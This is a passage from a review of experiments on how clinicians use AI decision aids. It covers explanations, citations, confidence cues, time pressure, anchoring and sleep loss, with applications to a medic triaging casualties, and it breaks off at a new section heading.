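A trial can test whether an explanation alerts clinicians to wrong outputs only if it includes wrong outputs, shows them with and without the explanation, and reports clinicians' responses to them separately from their responses to correct outputs.

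### Early trials, 2017 to 2023

Lundberg and colleagues replayed recorded operations to five anaesthetists, who estimated the risk of low oxygen for 198 whole operations and for the next five minutes at 523 moments. Before an operation, unaided anaesthetists ranked a patient who would have low oxygen above one who would not 60% of the time, which rose to 76% when they saw the predicted risk and its explanation. For the next five minutes, the figures were 66% without this help and 78% with it.

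Nobody saw the risk estimate without the explanation, so the gain may have come entirely from the estimate. Prescience alone scored 83% and 81%, better than the anaesthetists who used it. When they disagreed with its estimate, they were more likely to be wrong than right, which suggests that the explanations did not help them recognise its mistakes. The paper's final version appeared in 2018, and eight years later Wang and colleagues still found no standard way to evaluate explanations in anaesthesia.

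Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, measured how much harm wrong advice does. They showed eight chest X-rays, each with advice, to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Each participant received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

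| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right diagnosis in both | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Gaube and colleagues call the people in the top row "susceptible", but two cases are too few to identify a type of person. Judging by the table, radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right in each case, 25% would miss both and 25% would get both right, which is close to what happened. Some of the misses would probably have occurred without the advice, but nobody read the X-rays unaided, so we can't tell how many.

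Physicians in the trial felt less confident when they relied on wrong advice, and radiologists rated the wrong advice as clearly worse than the right advice. The trial did not test explanations, but an explanation might have given these physicians something specific to doubt.

Adding an explanation to an AI's advice made little difference to what intensive-care doctors prescribed. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor saw 16 cases, some with no help, some with other doctors' doses, some with an AI's suggested doses, and some with the AI's doses and a list of the inputs that most influenced them. Compared with no help, the AI's suggestion alone changed the fluid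 dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with the list of inputs changed it by 85 ml an hour.

Doctors rated the lists at about 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the explained advice. The trial couldn't show whether the lists helped doctors reject bad doses, because there is no agreed right dose for these patients. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) later tested physicians with safe and unsafe recommendations in a physical simulation. After seeing the AI's doses, physicians changed the prescriptions they had already settled on in 105 of 228 trials.

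*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the early trial best suited to the warning-cue test. Clinicians received predictions about the same three heart and lung conditions that the group later used in its trial of withheld predictions. According to the medical news site MDedge, 226 clinicians saw the predictions with image explanations and 231 saw them without, and each judged nine patients. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

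The standard model with explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A summary by the charity Patient Safety Learning (2023) reports that the biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points and explanations did not reduce the harm.

These explanations did look different when the model was biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians did not benefit from this warning, plausibly because they had to work out from colour over a bone that the model was treating thin bone as a sign of age, and age as a sign of disease. A medic with only seconds to decide is unlikely to work that out.

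### Heatmaps and similar cases

Similar cases seem a more natural aid, because clinicians already compare patients with others they have seen. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tested them on 69 physicians, who each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays. For some X-rays, the screen showed the AI's diagnosis beside four confirmed examples of that diagnosis. For others, physicians saw a heatmap, only the AI's answer, or no AI. The table shows how often the physicians were right.

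| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Answer only | 64% | 27% |
| Answer and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Answer and similar cases | 69% | 27% |

Neither explanation helped when the AI was wrong. Those X-rays were hard, and physicians without AI did just as badly on them, so the low accuracy in the last column is weak evidence for Solomon and colleagues' view that physicians trust AI too much. Only 24% of unaided answers were right, which left little room for wrong advice to lower accuracy, so the trial could not measure over-reliance well. Each physician also saw only three X-rays per display.

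The review of medical imaging describes a similar result for heatmaps on brain scans. It rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

Some trials found that explanations improved clinicians' accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy when the AI gave no explanations and 82.7% when it did. Accuracy rose for 34 of them, fell for 20 and did not change for 22. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports better accuracy, but its participants saw only correct advice, so any display that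 made them follow advice more often would have improved their results. The dermatologists' average could also have risen because they followed more of the correct advice, without catching more of the wrong advice.

### Written rationales

Language models can write a fluent case for almost any diagnosis, so their rationales are hard for clinicians to judge. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked alone. The others saw answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a step-by-step rationale for one diagnosis.

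Radiologists with the rationale did best, at 12.2 percentage points above those who worked alone and 7.2 above those with the short answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Their own breakdown of how often radiologists gave the model's diagnosis doesn't support this:

| Format | Model's diagnosis right | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
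|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 81% to 90% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 75% to 88% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 91% to 94% | 30.4% |

(The ranges cover cases with right and wrong explanations. For the list, the figures refer to its first diagnosis.)

Radiologists followed wrong answers as often with the rationale as with the short answer. They followed right answers slightly more often when the rationale contained errors (94.0%) than when it didn't (90.8%), which suggests they judged the diagnosis rather than the reasoning. The model was also right in 80% of cases when it wrote a rationale, compared with 75% when it gave the short answer. The rationale group's lead remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. However, the rationale made no significant difference in cases where the model was right in all three formats or wrong in all three.

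The list was less effective as a warning than either of the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give an illusion of completeness, so radiologists stop looking for a sixth. A list that always has five entries also doesn't show how uncertain the model is, unlike the prediction sets that helped lay people, which grew longer when the model was less certain.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested four displays on lay people and primary care physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with advice from an AI that was right about ten of them. The table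 shows how the advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Same, with heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Same, with similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Same, with written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong. A warning cue would have produced the opposite pattern in the second column. By these figures, adding a rationale to the prediction improves lay people's average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the rationale, even though it also makes people most likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

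The rationales misled people because a language model wrote them to fit the AI's prediction. For one harmless but unusual mole that the AI had called a melanoma, the rationale was that one half did not match the other. Irregular shape is a real sign of melanoma, and the mole was somewhat irregular. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

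The 153 physicians had a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs without a list of options. Wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy with any display, and Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. But the physicians named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time without AI help, so here too their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would count as unaffected.

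Better evidence that expertise protects people comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This comparison is still imperfect because Xu and colleagues call people "deferential" if they were right only when the AI was right, which could also describe someone who knew little dermatology and never looked at the advice.

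Physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better with written rationales than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08). When the AI was wrong, it also matched better with rationales than with the other displays. The rationales didn't make physicians more accurate than the bare prediction did. Knowing which diagnoses are uncertain is more useful to a physician who can order a test than to a medic who can't.

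Seeing the AI's answer first may also make physicians more deferential. The deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when physicians saw the AI's answer and rationale before making their own diagnosis than when they answered first. Final accuracy was about the same. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. A medic could do this by examining the casualty before looking at the tablet, but not when using the tablet to choose whom to examine.

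### Citations that seem to support the answer

A citation lets the reader check an answer against a source that the model did not write. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what physicians do with this opportunity. They built CORA, a language-model assistant that searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer. Each of 46 physicians working in dermatology answered 16 multiple-choice questions in three steps:

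1. They answered alone.
2. They saw CORA's answer and rated whether each cited passage supported it.
3. They kept or changed their own answer.

Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64.3% of the time. They kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and CORA was wrong. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of cases, so physicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of its answers.

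A lack of supporting citations was a partial warning that CORA's answer was wrong. Three physicians rated the cited passages for each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues used the majority rating. Their percentages imply that 13 of CORA's 24 wrong answers had no supporting passage, compared with 25 of its 168 right answers, so missing support was about 3.6 times as common with wrong answers. But the other 11 wrong answers, nearly half, seemed to have support.

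Physicians' behaviour differed sharply according to their own ratings:

| | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept their own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No passage seemed to support CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The trial can't establish that citations persuaded physicians to give up right answers, although it looks as if they did. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, and those who were already sure it was wrong may have judged its sources more harshly. No group saw the answers without citations, and the last column is based on only 48 decisions.

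The physicians may also have given too much weight to missing support. In the bottom row, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times, so an unsupported answer was still twice as likely to be right as the physician's own. By mostly rejecting such answers, physicians avoided 23 errors but kept 33 of their own. Missing support can signal a higher risk of error without being a strong enough reason to overrule a good algorithm. However, the trial favored CORA by using only questions for which its search had found enough material.

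Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. This would help with questions about treatment rules, which are the same for every patient. A guideline passage can support the rule that a bleeding patient needs blood, but it can't show that a particular casualty is bleeding.

### Where explanations could still help

The strongest argument for showing inputs is that a clinician can check them. If a blood pressure cuff has slipped or a finger sensor has recorded movement as a pulse, the list of main factors may contain a reading that makes no sense for the patient. Such a reading would pass the warning-cue test, since it can both cause the wrong output and appear in the explanation. But none of the trials above deliberately included a faulty reading to see whether clinicians would catch it, so they don't directly support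 the argument.

The usefulness of a list of inputs also depends on the tool. Prescience draws on 3,905 features, far more than an anaesthetist can watch, while APPRAISE-HRI uses only three, which the medic may already be watching on a monitor. A list also can't show information the model lacks. If a casualty's heart is slow from cold and the algorithm misses the bleeding as a result, the explanation will show an accurate pulse and give no sign of the error.

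Clinicians can sometimes spot implausible reasoning. Several doctors in Nagendran's study commented that the inputs on their lists made no physiological sense. However, a model can find real patterns that doctors don't recognise, so reasoning that seems strange may still be sound. Developers can judge this better because they can compare hundreds of explanations. A developer who saw the biased model highlight bone in one elderly patient after another would have a good chance of working out what was wrong before any clinician used it.

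Explanations may also help people learn a tool's limits over time. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had used AI for chest X-rays daily for four years. One described rechecking any spot that the AI flagged and she had missed. Another said that she and her colleagues had learned which findings the AI often gets wrong and rechecked them. The interviews did not measure whether the radiologists caught more errors.

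These radiologists read about 31 chest X-rays a day, but a medic may go months without seeing a bleeding casualty, so this learning would have to happen in training. Gaube and colleagues propose showing new users a library of test cases that demonstrates a system's strengths and weaknesses. For a haemorrhage tool, instructors could include casualties who are very cold or have a slipped sensor or a faint pulse, and reveal after each case whether the patient was bleeding.

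## Experiments with a time limit

Most clinicians in the trials of confidence scores and explanations had no time limit, but medics have to decide quickly. Hurrying could change the effect of a display because it leaves them less time to take in a probability or a warning and to check whether the algorithm's answer fits the patient.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the medic's problem. The researchers designed a display for emergency department teams who must decide within minutes whether a badly injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

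### What trauma physicians asked for

Mastrianni and colleagues first asked 79 physicians at an American children's hospital what they would want to know when an AI system advised them about a transfusion, and 19 replied.

| Information | Physicians who wanted it |
|---|---|
| Recommended treatment | 17 (89%) |
| Probability that the patient will receive the treatment | 15 (79%) |
| Patient data the model used | 15 (79%) |
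| How the developers trained and validated the model | 3 (16%) |
| How well the model performs | 3 (16%) |

The physicians wanted the probability but mostly not the information that would tell them how far to believe it.

In interviews with nine emergency physicians, some found a risk level hard to interpret by itself. One said that "medium risk" would leave them asking, "is it recommended, or is it not?" The label doesn't show whether the risk is high enough that treating would do less harm than waiting. A recommendation answers the question, but it relies on someone else's view of how bad each mistake would be. The interviewees also worried about the legal consequences of overruling a recommendation, especially one kept in the hospital's records.

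### Two minutes to decide

The experiment took place online with 35 surgeons, emergency physicians and critical care staff from six hospital systems. Each worked through 12 cases based on real children. A recorded voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings, much as a team leader would hear them at the bedside. The recording lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants then had 30 more seconds on a countdown. For each child, they decided whether to transfuse and whether to call for brain surgery.

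The researchers picked cases in which a statistical model had put the risk of one of these treatments near the middle of its range. Half of the children had needed the treatment in question and half had not. Each participant saw three kinds of screen:

- **No AI:** three cases with only the voice and a vital-signs monitor.
- **Summary:** three cases in which the screen also listed the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones.
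- **Summary and recommendation:** six cases with the same summary, followed at the end of the report by a risk figure and a recommendation for each treatment.

The researchers set each participant's 12 recommendations themselves instead of using a real algorithm. Nine were right and three were wrong, and the wrong ones appeared only for borderline decisions. Participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

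The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). Based on the paper's counts, accuracy rose from about 56% to about 64%. The summary alone had a smaller effect that could easily be chance (odds ratio 1.26, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.98). The difference between the two AI screens was also not significant, and neither screen made people slower.

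The risk figures and the recommendations appeared together, so the effect of the probability alone is unknown. The model produced the risk figures, but the researchers based the recommendations on what each child had actually needed. A participant could therefore see a middling risk beside a firm, correct recommendation, which a real system would have trouble producing from the same data.

### Where the improvement came from

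The timing data cast doubt on how much the recommendations themselves contributed. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right, grouped by when they chose them.

| | Chosen during the report | Chosen after the report |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The recommendation appeared only when the report ended, and until then the two AI screens worked the same way. Yet participants in the bottom row were already more accurate during the report. The comparison slightly favors them, because anyone who corrected a wrong answer after seeing a recommendation moved from the first column to the second. Restoring those 16 wrong answers would lower the 64% only to about 61%. The recommendation itself can't explain the rest of the gap, which could come from chance, easier cases or closer attention from people who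 expected a recommendation.

In a third of the decisions in this condition (134 of 408), participants had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. In the other 274, they were right 61% of the time, not much more often than with no AI.

The paper's counts also show what participants did when they already had an answer and the recommendation contradicted it:

- When their answer was wrong and the recommendation right, they switched in 15 of 66 cases (23%).
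- When their answer was right and the recommendation wrong, they kept it in 29 of 31 cases (94%).

The paper also lists 15 decisions in which someone switched to a wrong answer after a correct recommendation. These would cancel the gains, but the breakdown containing this figure doesn't add up to the stated total, so the 15 may be a misprint.

Like the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, these clinicians mostly kept their own answers. Mastrianni and colleagues found no significant difference in the clinicians' accuracy between cases with right and wrong recommendations. Their test included decisions made before any recommendation appeared, which would shrink any difference. Among participants who waited to see a recommendation, final answers were right 65% of the time after a right one and 51% after a wrong one. This gap may not be due to over-reliance, because the wrong recommendations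 all concerned borderline decisions, which were harder.

Participants gave about half of their first answers after the ambulance report and the first hospital vital signs but before hearing the examination findings, and they later changed only 11% of their answers. A system that waits for all the findings may give better advice, but many clinicians will have decided by then. Earlier advice can still influence the decision, though it is based on less information.

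Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it prompted a second look. Others distrusted the system because nobody had told them how it was trained, and a surgical resident expected it to be hard to overrule an AI of unknown accuracy. Hardly any of the physicians in the survey had asked for that information.

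The study provides little evidence about the effects of time pressure. All participants had the same time limit, so there was no unhurried group for comparison, and time ran out in only eight of 816 decisions.

### Why the first answer sticks

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial number or answer and adjust it too little. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop once they reach a plausible answer, and may stop sooner when hurried. The anchor can be the algorithm's answer or the person's own first impression.

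Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, describe anchoring on an algorithm with a modified version of the odds calculation used earlier for APPRAISE-HRI:

- Final odds = (prior odds)^c × (likelihood ratio of the evidence)^a × (likelihood ratio of the algorithm's answer)^b

Someone who weighs everything correctly has *a*, *b* and *c* all equal to 1. Anchoring on the algorithm means that *b* is greater than 1. Suppose a medic starts at even odds that a casualty is bleeding, then notices pallor and confusion, which together are three times as common in bleeding patients. The algorithm outputs "not bleeding", which it does half as often for bleeding patients as for others. The correct odds are 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, or a 60% probability of bleeding. If *b* is 2, the odds are 1 × 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, or 43%, so the medic thinks that the casualty is probably not bleeding.

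Rastogi and colleagues tested whether having more time makes people anchor less on an AI's prediction. They asked 47 members of the public to predict whether students would pass a course. After 15 practice cases, participants judged 36 students with the AI's prediction on the screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85% accurate, but only 58% of its predictions for these 36 students were right. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions to create mistakes that participants had a fair chance of noticing.

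Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other 28 cases, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time under either time limit. So the extra time helped them reject the planted mistakes without making them more suspicious of the AI in general.

The AI also made seven genuine mistakes in the 28 other cases, and extra time helped little with those. Extra time helps people who know, or can find out, something that contradicts the algorithm. A medic would therefore gain more from using an extra fifteen seconds to look under a casualty's jacket than to keep studying the screen.

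### Advice before or after a first judgement

If people anchor on whichever answer comes first, the order should determine which mistake a hurried person makes. They risk over-relying on the algorithm if they see its answer before giving their own, and under-relying on it if they answer first.

Research on lay people supports both parts of this prediction, though not uniformly. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer spatial puzzles and estimate quantities before they saw an AI's suggestion. Participants followed the suggestion more often when they had longer to consider it. Extra time had the opposite effect in the student experiment, where the AI's answer came first, but in both cases it helped people move away from the answer they started with. Shortening the time before the first answer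 had no consistent effect.

But hurried people don't always stick to their first answer. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice that was wrong half the time. In one part of the experiment, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds. Among those who saw a written explanation of the advice, the time limit made people less likely to correct a wrong answer and less likely to keep a right one. People judge such reviews barely better than chance, so these participants had little reason to stick to their first answers. They also rushed more than they needed to, taking 20 seconds on average.

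*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) contains the best comparison of the two orders. In its second experiment, 316 members of the public spent 20 minutes prescribing medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules to lists of symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best answer earned half a point. Half of the participants saw a timer that suggested 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up, but they could keep working after that.

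| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, no advice | 66% | 86 | – |
| No timer, advice first | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, no advice | 51% | 44 | – |
| Timer, advice first | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, seeing the advice first made no significant difference. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien and followed much more of the bad advice, but their average score was about the same.

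Which order is better depends on how many patients are waiting. At these speeds, someone who sees the advice first treats about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and scores about 22 points, while someone who answers first treats about 22 and scores about 17. But the person who sees the advice first also accepts bad advice about seven times, compared with four for the person who answers first. Speed may be worth the extra mistakes when one medic has thirty casualties, but probably isn't when there are only three.

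### Making people commit or wait

Asking for an answer before showing the advice is a form of cognitive forcing, which adds a step that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Other forms delay the advice or hide it until the user asks for it. Swaroop and colleagues credit the use of cognitive forcing with AI advice to Buçinca and others, who found in 2021 that it reduced over-reliance. Xu and colleagues' recommendation that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's is also a form of cognitive forcing.

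The gain has two drawbacks. First, it added 14 seconds per decision in the alien experiment when the timer was running. At that rate, three casualties would take an extra 42 seconds and thirty would take an extra seven minutes. Second, people who have already committed to an answer also reject more good advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing made people less likely to accept AI recommendations, whether or not they were right, and made users find the systems less useful. Their own study unintentionally had a form of cognitive forcing, because most recommendations arrived after participants had given a first answer. Participants then ignored most of the recommendations that would have corrected them.

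Answering before seeing the aid's advice looks better when the same time limit applies to both orders. Rieger and Manzey note in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* that time pressure usually harms unaided visual search and that a decision aid might cancel the harm. Their earlier luggage-screening experiments gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. When the aid's advice came before the inspection, the shorter time reduced performance as much as it did without an aid. When the advice came afterwards, the shorter time did not measurably reduce performance. Even so, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

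The extra step of answering before seeing the advice could be reserved for the people and cases that need it. In the alien experiment, participants who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half tended to do so in the second half too. An exploratory analysis of participants who saw a random mix of screens suggests that, on hard puzzles under time pressure, answering first raised this group's scores from 55% to 70%. Participants who followed less bad advice did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. A training exercise could show which group a medic belongs to, although nobody has tested whether medics who follow bad advice on puzzles also do so when treating casualties.

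### When more reliance is an improvement

Time pressure can improve results if it makes people follow an algorithm that performs better than they do. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises an earlier finding that operators with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, whereas hurried operators followed it and did as well or better. In a simulated drone task, time pressure also made people depend more on an aid, which improved results when the aid was very reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

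When a medic and an algorithm disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a casualty is bleeding, one of them must be right. If time pressure makes the medic defer to the algorithm more often, regardless of who is right, accuracy rises only if the algorithm is right in more than half of their disagreements. An algorithm that is right 90% of the time overall can still be wrong in most disagreements if its mistakes are ones a medic can easily spot. Missing a bleed is also usually worse than a false alarm, so the algorithm must be right more often to justify deferring to "not bleeding" than to "bleeding".

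### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts under a much tighter time limit also relied more on an algorithm, but only slightly. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Participants did this alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images had a ten-second limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

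Participants working alone were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the time limit and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2, so the advice helped and may have reduced the effect of the limit.

The laboratory test that depends on these estimates needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers also checked which side of 25% each estimate fell on. In 38 of 560 cases (7%), a participant's own estimate was on the correct side, but their final estimate was on the wrong side, as was the AI's. The opposite happened in 29 cases. The advice made the estimates more accurate on average, but more of these changes harmed the decision they were meant to inform than helped it.

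The paper calls the 38 cases automation bias, which is probably too strong. People who estimate the same image twice give somewhat different answers, so some estimates near 25% would have crossed that threshold without any advice. A control group that repeated the task without AI would have shown how many.

There were 19 such cases with the time limit and 19 without it. The average error in them was larger with the limit (27.8 points compared with 19.4), and the paper concludes that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. However, with only 19 widely varying cases in each condition, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

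The evidence on anchoring is firmer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the experiment and measured how far participants moved from their own first estimate towards the AI's. They moved 48% of the way without the time limit and 54% with it, a statistically significant difference. If a pathologist first estimated 20% and the AI said 40%, the final estimate would be about 29.6% without the limit and 30.8% with it. This 1.2-point difference matters only near a threshold. Moving about halfway isn't necessarily a mistake, since averaging two independent estimates is often sensible. But participants also moved towards the AI's poor estimates, which is worrying, although they moved less far.

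### A confidence label and extra time

A system could prompt people to slow down only when the algorithm's confidence is low. Rastogi and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 479 members of the public, who again predicted students' results. Participants could see three useful facts that the AI lacked, so they had information to add. The table shows how often participants were right when the AI was wrong and had low confidence, which is when slowing down should help most.

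| Group | Time for these cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% |
| AI, same time for every case | 18 seconds | 36.4% |
| AI, time assigned at random | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% |
| AI, more time when its confidence was low | 25 seconds | 37.5% |
| Same, with confidence labelled "low" or "high" | 25 seconds | 43.8% |

Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy, even when the AI's confidence in it was low. Extra time alone recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, while extra time with a label recovered about a quarter of it. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group because the improvement affected only a minority of cases.

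The group with extra time but no label had only ten seconds for each of the AI's high-confidence predictions, and also agreed with them less often (84%, compared with 88% in the groups with equal or random times). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending extra time only on low-confidence predictions made the AI seem worse than it was. A display that slows people down should therefore show them the reason for the delay.

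This experiment seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing a confidence cue and a time limit together. It can't separate their effects, because no group saw the label without the extra time. The label might have worked just as well in ten seconds, or it might have been useless to people who had no time to act on it. No published experiment appears to have varied the two independently, with clinicians or anyone else. Doing so would take four groups, one for each combination of cue or no cue and short or long time limit, and enough wrong advice to measure how often each group followed it.

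### A countdown and a queue of casualties

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Triage is similar, because a medic who spends another minute on one casualty has a minute less for the others. A countdown on each decision doesn't reproduce this trade-off. Of these experiments, only the alien task had anything like it, because its participants could treat more patients by spending less time on each.

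A voice also told the trauma clinicians every finding, whereas a medic has to examine the casualty, control bleeding and watch the tablet at the same time. Competing tasks and lack of sleep may weaken attention in ways that a countdown alone doesn't.

Experience may also matter, since the pathologists with more years in the job relied less on the AI. A newly qualified medic may behave more like the lay participants than like a surgeon, particularly if the tablet shows its answer before the medic has touched the casualty.

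## Experiments on sleep loss, stress and competing tasks

At the end of a long night, even with a minute for each casualty, a medic may be too sleepy to notice that an amber bar on the display has turned red, or too busy tightening a tourniquet to look. Most experiments on tired or busy people were run in simulated cockpits and control rooms, so how far their results apply to a medic depends on the task.

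### Twenty hours awake

In a 2011 study at the Berlin Institute of Technology, tired people relied less on an automated aid, even though checking its output took effort. The researchers had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system, which controlled oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide until a valve leaked or something else failed. The aid then named the fault, and students could open the relevant gauges to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair. For half of the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they had confirmed it. The researchers told all the students that the aid was reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses.

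Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the day session first. The aid diagnosed every fault correctly until late in the second session, when it made its only mistake. Sixteen students therefore encountered the mistake when rested and 16 when short of sleep.

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Average time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
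| Relevant gauges opened | 92% | 97% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

The seven rested students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened an average of 62% of the gauges they needed, while the nine who rejected it had opened all of them. By an exact test on the counts of students who followed it, a gap as large as 7 to 1 would occur about 4% of the time if sleep loss made no difference. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing, but the estimate of its size is rough because each student saw only one wrong diagnosis.

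The extra care slowed students on a second task, which was to click an icon whenever it appeared. At night they became slower at this as the session went on, even with the aid's help. For the last 40 minutes of each session, students worked without the aid. Those whose aid had carried out repairs then took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those whose aid had only diagnosed faults did not. A tired medic whose tablet fails may likewise cope better if the tablet had been giving advice than if it had been making the decisions.

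The researchers suggest that sleepy people check more to compensate because they know they are impaired, or because checking helps them stay awake. They expect the second effect mainly when there is little else to do, which is rarely true for a medic. The impairment was also mild, as average reaction time on a standard alertness test rose only from 293 to 309 milliseconds. Checking took a few clicks, whereas a medic may have to cut off clothing and examine an abdomen.

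Longer sleep loss may weaken a different ability, that of adapting to new information. *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* describes a Washington State University experiment in which 13 of 26 healthy adults stayed awake for 62 hours. Participants did a simple task that required them to adapt as the situation changed. In the university's account, *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, Ferguson warns that sleep loss may make it harder for doctors, soldiers and others to adapt to the unexpected. A medic in this condition might check the first output carefully, class the casualty as stable, and then fail to revise that judgement when the score falls.

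The aid in the Berlin experiment showed no confidence score, and no published experiment appears to have tested an AI confidence display on sleep-deprived clinicians or medics. The two experiments suggest that such a test should include both outputs that are wrong from the start and outputs that change after the user has decided.

### Pilots and an icing aid that showed its confidence

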